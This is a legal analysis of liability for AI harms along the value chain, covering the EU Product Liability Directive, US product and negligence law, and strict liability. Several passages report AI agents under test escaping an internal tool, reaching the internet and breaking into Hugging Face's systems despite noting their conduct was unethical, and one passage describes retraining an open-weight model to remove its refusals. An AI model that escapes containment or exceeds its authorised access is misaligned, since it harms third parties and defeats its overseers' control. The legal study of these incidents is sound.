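The Directive's list of liable companies is longer than "the manufacturer".

| Company | When it is liable | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | It developed the product, had it developed, or put its own name on it | I, and also C if it presents the assistant as its own |
| Manufacturer of a component | Its defective component made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer had agreed to the integration | Probably M |
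| Substantial modifier | It changed the product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplied it or put it into service | Nobody |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU; if it has neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable | Depends on where I and M are |
| Distributor | It fails to name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | Nobody, unless I uses a reseller |
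| Online platform | As for a distributor, but only if consumers would think that it or a trader under its control supplied the product | Nobody, unless C or the patient got the assistant through one |

M's place in the table depends on whether its model is a component. The Directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. A model that M runs on its own servers seems to fit, because the assistant could not answer without it. MLex adds that the *Krone* ruling concerned a product rather than a component, which makes it a weaker defence for a model developer.

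M's model would still have to be defective itself. M's best argument would be that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to recognise every unusual infection. That argument is weaker because M sells to medical start-ups and has found in its own tests that the model underrates urgency. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. M's general caution about medical use would help to show what people could expect of the model, but it would not decide whether the model was defective.

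The assistant looks more clearly defective. When a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. A triage assistant exists partly to spot emergencies. I could point to the manual, which told clinics to have a nurse check the advice, but courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a company that sells to busy clinics can expect some of them to skip the check.

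### Losses the Directive leaves out

Individuals alone can claim under the Directive, and only for three kinds of damage. The first is death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The second is damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work. The third is the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Victims can recover all the financial losses that result from a qualifying injury, and national law cannot cap the amount. The patient would recover the full cost of care and all lost earnings.

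The Directive does not cover many typical AI harms. It gives no claim to a job applicant whom a biased system rejects, an investor who follows bad financial advice, someone whose medical records leak, or a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into. These victims may have rights under other laws, but they lose the advantage of not having to prove fault.

### The defences

The manufacturer of an ordinary product can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This defence is largely unavailable for software that the manufacturer still controls, including software that it can update or lets another company update. Company I could not blame the model version that Company M introduced three weeks before the incident, because Company I had agreed to build its product on a model that Company M kept updating. A manufacturer also cannot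 use this defence if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety.

A company is also exempt if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. I had never heard of the weakness with infections, but M had found it by testing, so it was plainly discoverable. Member states can keep existing rules that deny this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

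M has its own defence as the maker of a component. It is not liable if the assistant's defect is attributable to I's design or to instructions that I gave M. I had told the model to ask few questions, so if a fuller conversation would have revealed the infection, M could attribute the defect to that choice. The patient's lawyer would reply that the model misjudged the symptoms it was given.

The nurses' failure to check the advice would not reduce what I or M owed the patient, since the Directive rules out a reduction for the acts of third parties. The patient's own negligence can reduce the compensation. The companies cannot limit their liability to the patient through their terms of use, though their contracts may affect how they divide the compensation between them.

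All of this assumes that I launched the assistant after 9 December 2026, but the patient used it before then, so the claim falls under the 1985 rules. Those rules do not mention software, so lawyers disagreed over whether software was a product. An older system can come under the new rules if a company substantially modifies it after 9 December 2026, because the Directive treats the result as a new product.

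### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depended on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. These rules would have helped people claim for some losses that product liability leaves out, including discrimination and harm to businesses. Since the Commission withdrew the proposal, as Mozilla (2025) points out, claimants and companies have faced different liability rules in 27 countries.

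The agent break-ins of summer 2026 revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the case for a renewed European approach. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told her that other members, including Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, had spoken publicly about gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

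Benifei and his colleagues have identified a gap, because a European company that suffers such a break-in cannot use the product liability rules. But the old proposal would only have made fault easier to prove. A developer that had taken reasonable care would still have owed nothing, so making developers pay for these incidents regardless of care would require a different law.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

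Without a statute like the EU's, American courts have had to decide whether AI is a product. In the best-known case, *Garcia*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, the company's two founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had begun using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and had exchanged intimate messages with chatbots that played fictional characters.

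In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of the plaintiff's claims proceed. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed the facts she alleged were true and decided only whether they could support a claim.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. The judge noted that courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products, and that they disagree about whether apps and social media are products. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave the chatbots human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects like these and not from the ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected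 by the First Amendment.

This distinction works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to medical advice, where the harm comes from words that result from the design. The patient's lawyer would have to argue that the claim is about how M built and tested the model, while M's lawyer would argue that it is about a wrong sentence.

The holding on Google matters more for the rest of the value chain. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google contributed technology and supplied computing services without which there would have been no product. The court found this enough to treat Google as a possible component manufacturer. But it added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

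Google rejected the ruling and told Law360 that it did not create or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with the family on undisclosed terms, so no court tested that denial against the evidence. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned, a history that *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog calls complex. An ordinary developer that sells access to thousands of customers could easily argue that its own case is different.

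### Verdicts and bills since Garcia

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman, K.G.M., for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. The European Law Institute describes the verdict as one of "defective and/or negligent design", so it does little to establish that software is a product. The case also concerned social media, not chatbots. Kumar and colleagues report that the companies planned to appeal. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. The Institute observes that settlements keep preventing the higher courts from giving a final ruling.

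Congress could settle the question with the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill was still pending when the Institute published its study in June 2026, and it has not passed since.

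New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would go further for chatbots. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would treat chatbots as consumer products and give providers a "duty to ensure that use of their chatbots does not cause injury". A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care or had not supplied the user directly. The bill covers both general-purpose chatbots and companion apps, and it applies to businesses that make a chatbot available as well as to developers. Under the bill, C might be liable along with its suppliers.

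A5607 draws on a model bill by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. An assembly committee approved A5607 on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and it went to the appropriations committee. Its duty to prevent injury, read literally, would make providers liable even when a chatbot has no defect. A second New Jersey bill, A5090, would instead give generative AI companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts to prevent specified kinds of harmful conduct.

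### Suppliers of sound components

The rule the Florida court applied to Google, the component-parts doctrine, is much older than AI. It makes a supplier liable for harm from a finished product if the supplier's component was itself defective and caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration created the defect that caused the harm. Working with a customer does not always count as substantial participation. In one case the court cited, a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not substantially participated in integrating them.

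In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, made jaw implants containing Teflon that it had bought from the chemical company DuPont. Many broke down inside patients' jaws. DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use and that Vitek would have to judge its safety itself. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which won nearly all the cases because Teflon was a sound material with many safe uses. Congress later gave suppliers of implant materials further protection, fearing that they would stop selling to device makers. The doctrine kept useful materials on the market, but it left many patients without a solvent company to sue.

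M would want to be treated like DuPont, because it sells a general-purpose model, it issued a general warning, and I, not M, designed the medical product. But DuPont had no further part in the implants after shipping its Teflon, whereas M runs the model every time a patient uses the assistant and can change it overnight. M also knew of a specific weakness that mattered to I's customers. A court might well decide that this weakness makes the component itself defective, in which case M's degree of participation would not matter.

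*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (*Journal of Tort Law*, 2025) draws on this doctrine to propose factors for AI cases. Courts would consider the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, and the context in which the deployer used the system. They would also consider whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and how large a part each company played in the outcome.

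Most of these factors count against M, which had the expertise and the test results and knew what I's product was. I's failure to repeat its tests counts against I, and C's unread messages count against C. The factors are fairer than a simple line between sound and defective components, but less predictable. They also turn a claim about a product into an inquiry into conduct, and one attraction of product liability was avoiding that inquiry.

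### Wrong advice that no tester could have foreseen

Suppose M and I had both tested thoroughly, and the assistant gave its bad advice because of a combination of words that no one would have thought to try. American courts that weigh risks and benefits would probably find no design defect, since they generally consider only foreseeable risks. A court that looks at consumer expectations might find one.

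The EU Directive's recitals weaken the defence the companies would raise, that the defect was undiscoverable. Under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Everyone in the industry knows that language models sometimes give confident wrong answers, even though nobody could have predicted this particular one.

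The result then depends on whether the court looks for a defect in the system as a whole or in a single answer. Suppose nurses wrongly reassure 50 of every 10,000 urgent patients, and the assistant wrongly reassures 20. If the court judges the whole system, it may well find the assistant safe, and those 20 patients will get no compensation. If it judges the single answer, every serious mistake becomes a defect, and the manufacturer will have to pay for 20 injuries even though its product prevented 30. The European Law Institute notes that injury alone does not prove a defect, because the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety. It adds that lawyers will keep disputing whether courts may weigh risks against benefits until the Court of Justice decides.

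Judging the system as a whole seems to fit the idea of a defect better. It would also mean that product liability cannot compensate everyone a reasonably safe AI system injures.

### A fault created by fine-tuning

Now suppose M's original model handled infections well. A specialist firm, F, trained it further on records from clinics that saw few serious illnesses, which made it too reassuring. Company I built its assistant on F's version.

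I is still liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. F is probably liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The AI Act, by contrast, gives F few duties because it used so little computing power. Under the Directive, a modification can be substantial if it changes a product's performance in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and increases the risk, regardless of how much computing it took. Where product safety law has its own test of a substantial modification, that test applies instead, so F might argue that the AI Act's rules should apply. This argument would not help F much, because the maker of a defective component is liable whether or not it counts as a substantial modifier.

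M would argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the model. In the United States that defence should normally succeed, unless M's engineers took a substantial part in the fine-tuning, for instance by helping F choose the training examples. In the EU it may fail if F used a fine-tuning service on M's servers. The Directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, and M sold F the means to make it. A court could reasonably distinguish permission to fine-tune from approval of F's particular changes, but the Directive does not clearly do so.

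### An open-weight model without its safeguards

In the last case, a developer releases an open-weight model that refuses to give instructions for making explosives at home. A hobbyist retrains it so that it no longer refuses and posts the new version online. A teenager follows its instructions, and the explosion injures a neighbour.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the neighbour has no claim under it against the hobbyist. The original developer may be exempt for the same reason. But many companies release open-weight models to attract paying customers, and some of their licences restrict how people may use the model. Those companies would have trouble showing that they supplied free and open-source software outside a commercial activity. If a business had built a paid app on the stripped model, it would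 be liable as the app's manufacturer, even if the original developer was exempt.

If the developer is not exempt, it will argue that the model was safe when released and that somebody else made it dangerous. New York's highest court accepted a similar defence in 1980, when an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker's hand was injured. In 1998, in a case about a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. A warning would do little to stop someone who removes the safeguards on purpose.

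The neighbour's lawyer could argue that the original design was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove. Developers know that people retrain open-weight models to remove safeguards, and training a model not to refuse can take far less skill than rebuilding a machine. But nobody yet knows how to make such safeguards permanent. If removability alone were a defect, nearly every capable open-weight model would be defective at release, and courts would in effect be banning a whole way of distributing software. Courts are more likely to leave that decision to legislators, and to find a defect only if the developer ignored a precaution that would have worked, such as removing the most dangerous material from the training data.

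In that event, the neighbour may be left with negligence claims against a teenager and an anonymous hobbyist. The Directive allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes when no company is liable under it, but does not require them to.

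## Fault, control and systems that act on their own

Negligence law covers some of the losses that product liability leaves out, and it applies whether or not AI counts as a product, but the claimant has to show that somebody was careless. A claim has four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm. A long value chain complicates each of them.

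### People the developer has never met

The California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 AI bill restates the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Since *MacPherson*, it has rarely mattered in physical injury cases whether the injured person had a contract with the defendant. Developer M therefore probably owed a duty of care to the patients of the health companies it supplied.

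The duty is less certain when one of the developer's own users does the harm. American courts generally do not require anyone to restrain another person, or to warn that person's victims, without a special relationship. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court found such a relationship between a psychotherapist and a patient who had spoken of killing a young woman. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge may test how far that idea extends, since a developer is not its users' therapist but may be able to see what they write. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

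Claimants can partly avoid this problem by alleging that the model itself contributed to the harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by a woman whose former boyfriend spread false clinical-style reports about her among her family and clients. She says ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and helped him write the reports, and that OpenAI failed to stop the harm.

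Negligence law often does not cover purely financial harm. California's highest court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income lost during a months-long leak at a gas storage site near Los Angeles, because they had suffered no injury to people or property. Hugging Face would meet the same objection if it claimed the cost of investigating the July break-in. It could reply that OpenAI's agents had tampered with its computers, which is closer to property damage.

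### What a careful developer would have done

Courts have no settled standard of care for AI developers. They can treat common practice among developers as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So OpenAI's point that other laboratories share the problem would not fully answer a negligence claim.

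Hand later expressed the test of reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose M supplies the model behind a hundred clinics like C, and each clinic can expect one serious injury from an underrated infection every 50 years. Together, the clinics can expect two injuries a year, with losses of €2,000,000. If a specific warning would prevent a quarter of these injuries, it is worth €500,000 a year. The warning might cost M €50,000 in staff time and lost sales, so M was careless not to send it.

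The calculation is closer for C. If a nurse's check costs €2 and the assistant gives advice 20,000 times a year, checking everything costs €40,000 a year, while C's expected loss from this fault is only €20,000. A court would probably still find C careless, because a nurse would catch other mistakes too and the manual required the check. An upstream precaution can be worth taking even when it prevents only a fraction of the injuries, because M pays for it once and it protects a hundred clinics.

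The figures above are invented, and the main difficulty in practice is that often nobody knows the probability. Blycha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents without using numbers. They argue that a responsible director could not deploy an unpredictable agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority, because an agent can do serious harm at scale before any human reviews its actions. Courts can use this as a minimum standard for deployers, but not to decide how much testing a developer should do.

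A developer's own promises may also create a duty. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking" alongside negligent design and failure to warn. Under that doctrine, a company that takes on a task it should recognise as necessary for other people's safety must perform it with reasonable care. M could be liable for the patient's injury if it had taken on the task of reporting weaknesses and start-up I relied on it to do so. The patient need not have heard of the promise, which makes this claim stronger than one based on promissory estoppel. However, courts disagree about whether a bare promise counts as taking on a task.

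### When a later actor relieves an earlier one

Several companies can cause the same injury. The patient usually has to show that the harm would not have happened but for a company's carelessness, and this could be true of companies M, I and C. M's best reply is that company I did not even repeat its tests when the model changed, so it would probably have ignored a more specific warning too.

M could also argue that later conduct by I and C was a superseding cause, meaning that it relieves M of liability. Ordinary carelessness seldom qualifies, because companies should expect it. Deliberate wrongdoing qualifies more often, though not if the defendant was supposed to guard against it.

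In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from a camp on an English island. They took one yacht and damaged another, whose owners alleged that the guards had been asleep. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for the damage even though the boys had acted deliberately, because guards on an island should expect escaping boys to take a boat. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives its model safeguards against helping criminals cannot assume that a user's crime always relieves it of liability. The question would be whether the safeguards were reasonable for the crimes the developer should have expected.

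A later actor's knowledge also matters. American drug makers can usually satisfy their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who then decides. If M had told I exactly which infections its model underrated, and I had sold the assistant unchanged, M could plausibly argue that responsibility had passed to I. M's general caution about medical use fell well short of such a warning.

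C's nurses failed to check the advice, but that probably doesn't relieve either supplier of liability, because understaffed clinics commonly cut corners. The answer would be different if a C employee had secretly rewritten the assistant's instructions to hurt a patient. Even then, liability might fall on I if it had let anyone at the clinic change those instructions.

### Whose act is it?

If one of C's nurses gives careless advice, C is liable for it even if C chose and trained the nurse well. Software is not an employee, so courts have to decide whether a similar rule applies when an AI assistant gives the advice. If they treat the assistant as equipment, C is liable only if its own staff were careless in choosing or using it. If they treat it like a nurse, C is liable whenever the advice falls below the standard of a competent nurse. Courts could also treat I as an independent contractor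 whose service C bought, which would help C because businesses are often not liable for a contractor's carelessness.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information given by the chatbot on its website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

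In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) sees the Air Canada case as a potential precedent that companies have a duty of care for their chatbots' performance. However, a small-claims tribunal cannot bind other courts, and Air Canada had made the error easy to prove by publishing the correct policy. The case also shows that a customer can sue the business that runs a chatbot without first finding out who supplied it. To recover anything from the supplier, that business would have to rely on its contract or bring a claim of its own.

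In June 2026 a German court went further and held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers themselves, and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google both develops the model and publishes the summaries, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. But the court's reasoning would also apply to a restaurant review site that publishes summaries written by another company's model. The site would be making the statements, so it could not avoid liability by blaming the developer. The ruling does not settle whether the developer would also be liable.

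Schneier calculates that Google's summaries could contain 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. He seems to assume that every search produces a summary, which makes the figure too high, and he accepts that most errors are harmless. But if even a small fraction caused harm, there would be many potential claimants.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a company further upstream, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and that employers rejected him every time. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim that Workday was such an agent. The judge relied on Mobley's allegation that the software recommended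 some candidates and rejected others, rather than simply applying the employers' own criteria. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the United States who chose to join. She did not decide in that order whether the software had discriminated.

The 2024 ruling makes it possible to sue an integrator directly and does not excuse the employers. It gives vendors a reason to leave more decisions to their customers, or to write contracts that appear to do so. A company that only supplied the language model inside such a tool would be harder to sue on this theory, because the employer would not have delegated any hiring decision to that company.

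Schneier would generally treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He argues that if a business would be liable for a human writer's mistake, it should be liable when an AI system makes the same mistake, because otherwise it would have a reason to replace its staff with AI to avoid liability. This is a strong argument for holding deployers liable, but it does not justify exempting developers. A clinic could be liable to its patient for an AI system's bad advice and still have a good claim against a developer that concealed the model's weakness.

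Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap" when agents from different organisations work together. Existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not which person or company is legally responsible for what it did there. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. The register would help victims of an anonymous agent find somebody to sue. It would have made little difference in *Moffatt* or the Google case, where the responsible business was obvious. It also would not show which of several known companies had been careless.

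### The defence that the AI did it

California has prohibited the argument that the tribunal rejected in the Air Canada case. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through Assembly Bill 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) gives the effective date as 1 January 2026. The bill's author, Maggy Krell, had in mind cases in which chatbots drew children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

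The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does not make any company liable, because the claimant still has to prove every element of the claim. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the section also allows evidence about the comparative fault of other people or entities, so defendants can blame one another. Comparative fault means dividing responsibility according to how much each party contributed.

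In a Californian version of the clinic case, the section would stop the companies from defending themselves by saying that the model had decided on its own to recommend a three-day wait. They could still blame each other. M, for example, could argue that I's instruction to ask few questions had caused the error, or that C should have had a nurse check the advice. M could also argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

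The prohibited defence that "the model acted on its own" and the permitted defence that "nobody could have predicted what the model would do" may rest on exactly the same evidence. Blycha and colleagues answer the second defence by arguing that courts generally require a defendant to have foreseen the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. On that view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the defendant.

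Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. Everything is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "AI agents sometimes do damage", and almost nothing is if it is as narrow as "agents will use stolen passwords to enter Hugging Face". A sensible description for the July break-in would be "agents that we are testing for hacking ability will attack somebody else's computers". In its suit, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in those circumstances.

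Developers will find it harder to claim surprise from now on. The November complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups lists further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a court must judge a company's care by what the company could have known when it acted, so incidents that came to light in September or October 2026 cannot show what OpenAI should have expected in July.

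### The private suit over Hugging Face

AB 316 features prominently in a suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed against OpenAI on 29 September 2026. According to the fuller accounts, LASST sued in its own name and seeks court orders, not damages, so Duball seems to be wrong to call the suit a class action. Hugging Face is not a party. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the complaint's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

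LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Normally, only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can sue under that act. LASST therefore uses the alleged breach as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show its own loss. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST claims to have diverted dozens of hours of staff time to briefing regulators, other organisations and the public about the incident.

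The staff time LASST spent may be enough to let it sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court held that an organisation can sue if it spent resources countering a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided it did not spend them on preparing the lawsuit. LASST's argument under AB 316 is weaker, because it concerns AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff". OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, and that LASST chose to spend time dealing with the consequences.

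LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not acting. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive had called on OpenAI to release the agents' records and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but neither demand was a lawsuit.

OpenAI told CNBC that the incident was serious but that the suit is "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). By early December the press had reported no ruling in the case.

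### Computer crime without a criminal

Under California's act, LASST has to prove that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused somebody to access them. AB 316 does not relieve LASST of proving knowledge, because it removes a defence and knowledge is part of the offence. OpenAI can deny that anyone at the company knew about the access without arguing that its agents acted autonomously.

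In 1991 a federal appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose program had crashed thousands of computers on the early internet. He had meant it to spread quietly between machines, but it copied itself far faster than he expected. The court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage. Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's machines before losing control of it, whereas nobody at OpenAI, as far as anyone has shown, meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The main federal offences still require intentional access, so they are hard to apply to the incident.

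One way around the problem would be to attribute the agents' apparent knowledge to the company. The complaint quotes METR's finding that some agents wrote in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If human employees had written that, a court could well treat their knowledge as OpenAI's. But treating a model's written reasoning as knowledge would be a large step, and basing an offence on it would be a larger one. It could also make a company guilty of a crime that none of its staff knew about or wanted.

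A more orthodox approach would look at what OpenAI's staff knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. According to the complaint, agents used a flaw in an internal software tool to reach the internet by 26 May and took control of the tool a month later. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later, and the attack followed on 10 and 11 July. If staff understood in early July that agents had been reaching outside systems, and restarted the tests expecting them to do it again, a court might find that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. If they had noticed only a fault in an internal tool, they were at most careless. California's complaint says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and LASST's case could depend on which it did.

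The order LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's systems, including through its agents. Even if the court granted it, another break-in that took OpenAI by surprise might not breach it. An order requiring specific safeguards during tests would be easier to enforce, because the court could check whether they were in place before anything went wrong.

Negligence suits an unintended break-in better, because a developer can be liable without knowing about the break-in if it failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. But negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss. A legislature could close this gap by making developers liable for reckless or careless testing that leads to unauthorised access, without treating them as hackers.

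### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

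One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water because they misunderstood what was happening in the reactor, and early accounts emphasised their mistakes. But a valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close.

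A more recent case only partly fits this idea. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers who had little to do for hours at a time. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since the job was to watch the road, but it was unfair that so little of the criminal blame reached the people who had designed that job.

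Suppose a nurse in the clinic case had read the assistant's advice that evening and approved it. I could say that a professional had made the final decision, and C could say that the nurse had failed to follow its procedures. Whether the nurse was negligent would depend on what a competent nurse would have done with the same information. If the screen showed only the recommendation and not the patient's symptoms, almost any nurse would have approved it. If it showed a clear description of a dangerous infection, the nurse would have had a real chance to prevent the injury and should bear some of the blame.

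Clinicians may feel safer from liability when they follow an AI system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. The participants read short written scenarios and did not deliberate as a jury would. But if real juries react similarly, a nurse who doubts an AI assistant's advice has a reason to keep quiet when that advice looks standard.

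C would normally pay for its nurse's negligence, so the nurse risks discipline, loss of a licence and guilt more than a €1,000,000 bill. But the clinic can itself become a crumple zone for its suppliers. I's manual told clinics to have a nurse check every piece of advice, which made C look careless whenever a check failed. Blaming C is fair if I gave clinics enough information and time to make the check worthwhile and C skipped it to save money. But if I marketed the assistant as a way to manage with fewer nurses, its instruction to check everything would be better evidence that it foresaw the danger than that it took reasonable care to prevent it.

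## Strict liability for developers: the argument and its critics

To win a negligence claim against developer M, the patient in the clinic case has to show what a careful developer would have done, and M holds most of the evidence. Product liability makes this easier, but it still requires a defect, and courts often decide whether a product is defective by asking whether its developer took enough care. Some scholars and campaigners want developers of the most capable models to pay for the harm those models cause, even if nobody can show a defect or a careless decision.

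Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers create risks for people who have no contract with them and no say in what they build.
2. Developers can reduce those risks more cheaply than anyone else.
3. Courts cannot reliably tell whether a developer took reasonable care.
4. Developers that expect to pay for harm will do more to prevent it.

If all four are true, developers should pay whether or not they were careless.

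In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil bases his version of the argument on an old rule about "abnormally dangerous" activities. Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with dynamite must compensate the people they injure, however careful they were. The rule covers uncommon activities that create large risks for others even when done carefully, and Weil argues that frontier AI development is one of them. American judges created the rule, so they could in principle extend it to AI without new legislation. But they do not apply it to driving, which kills many people, because driving is so common. Much would therefore depend on whether a court considered the activity to be training frontier models, which few companies do, or using them, which is far more common.

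### The economics of accidents

Much of the theory behind the argument comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who analysed in the 1980s how liability rules affect a company that wants to keep its costs down. Such a company takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than the liability it would avoid. Shavell showed that when only the company can prevent an accident, negligence and strict liability both lead it to take every worthwhile precaution, if courts know which precautions are worthwhile.

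Under negligence, victims bear the losses from accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Strict liability shifts those losses to the company, which therefore has to consider whether the activity is worth its remaining risk, as well as how carefully to carry it out.

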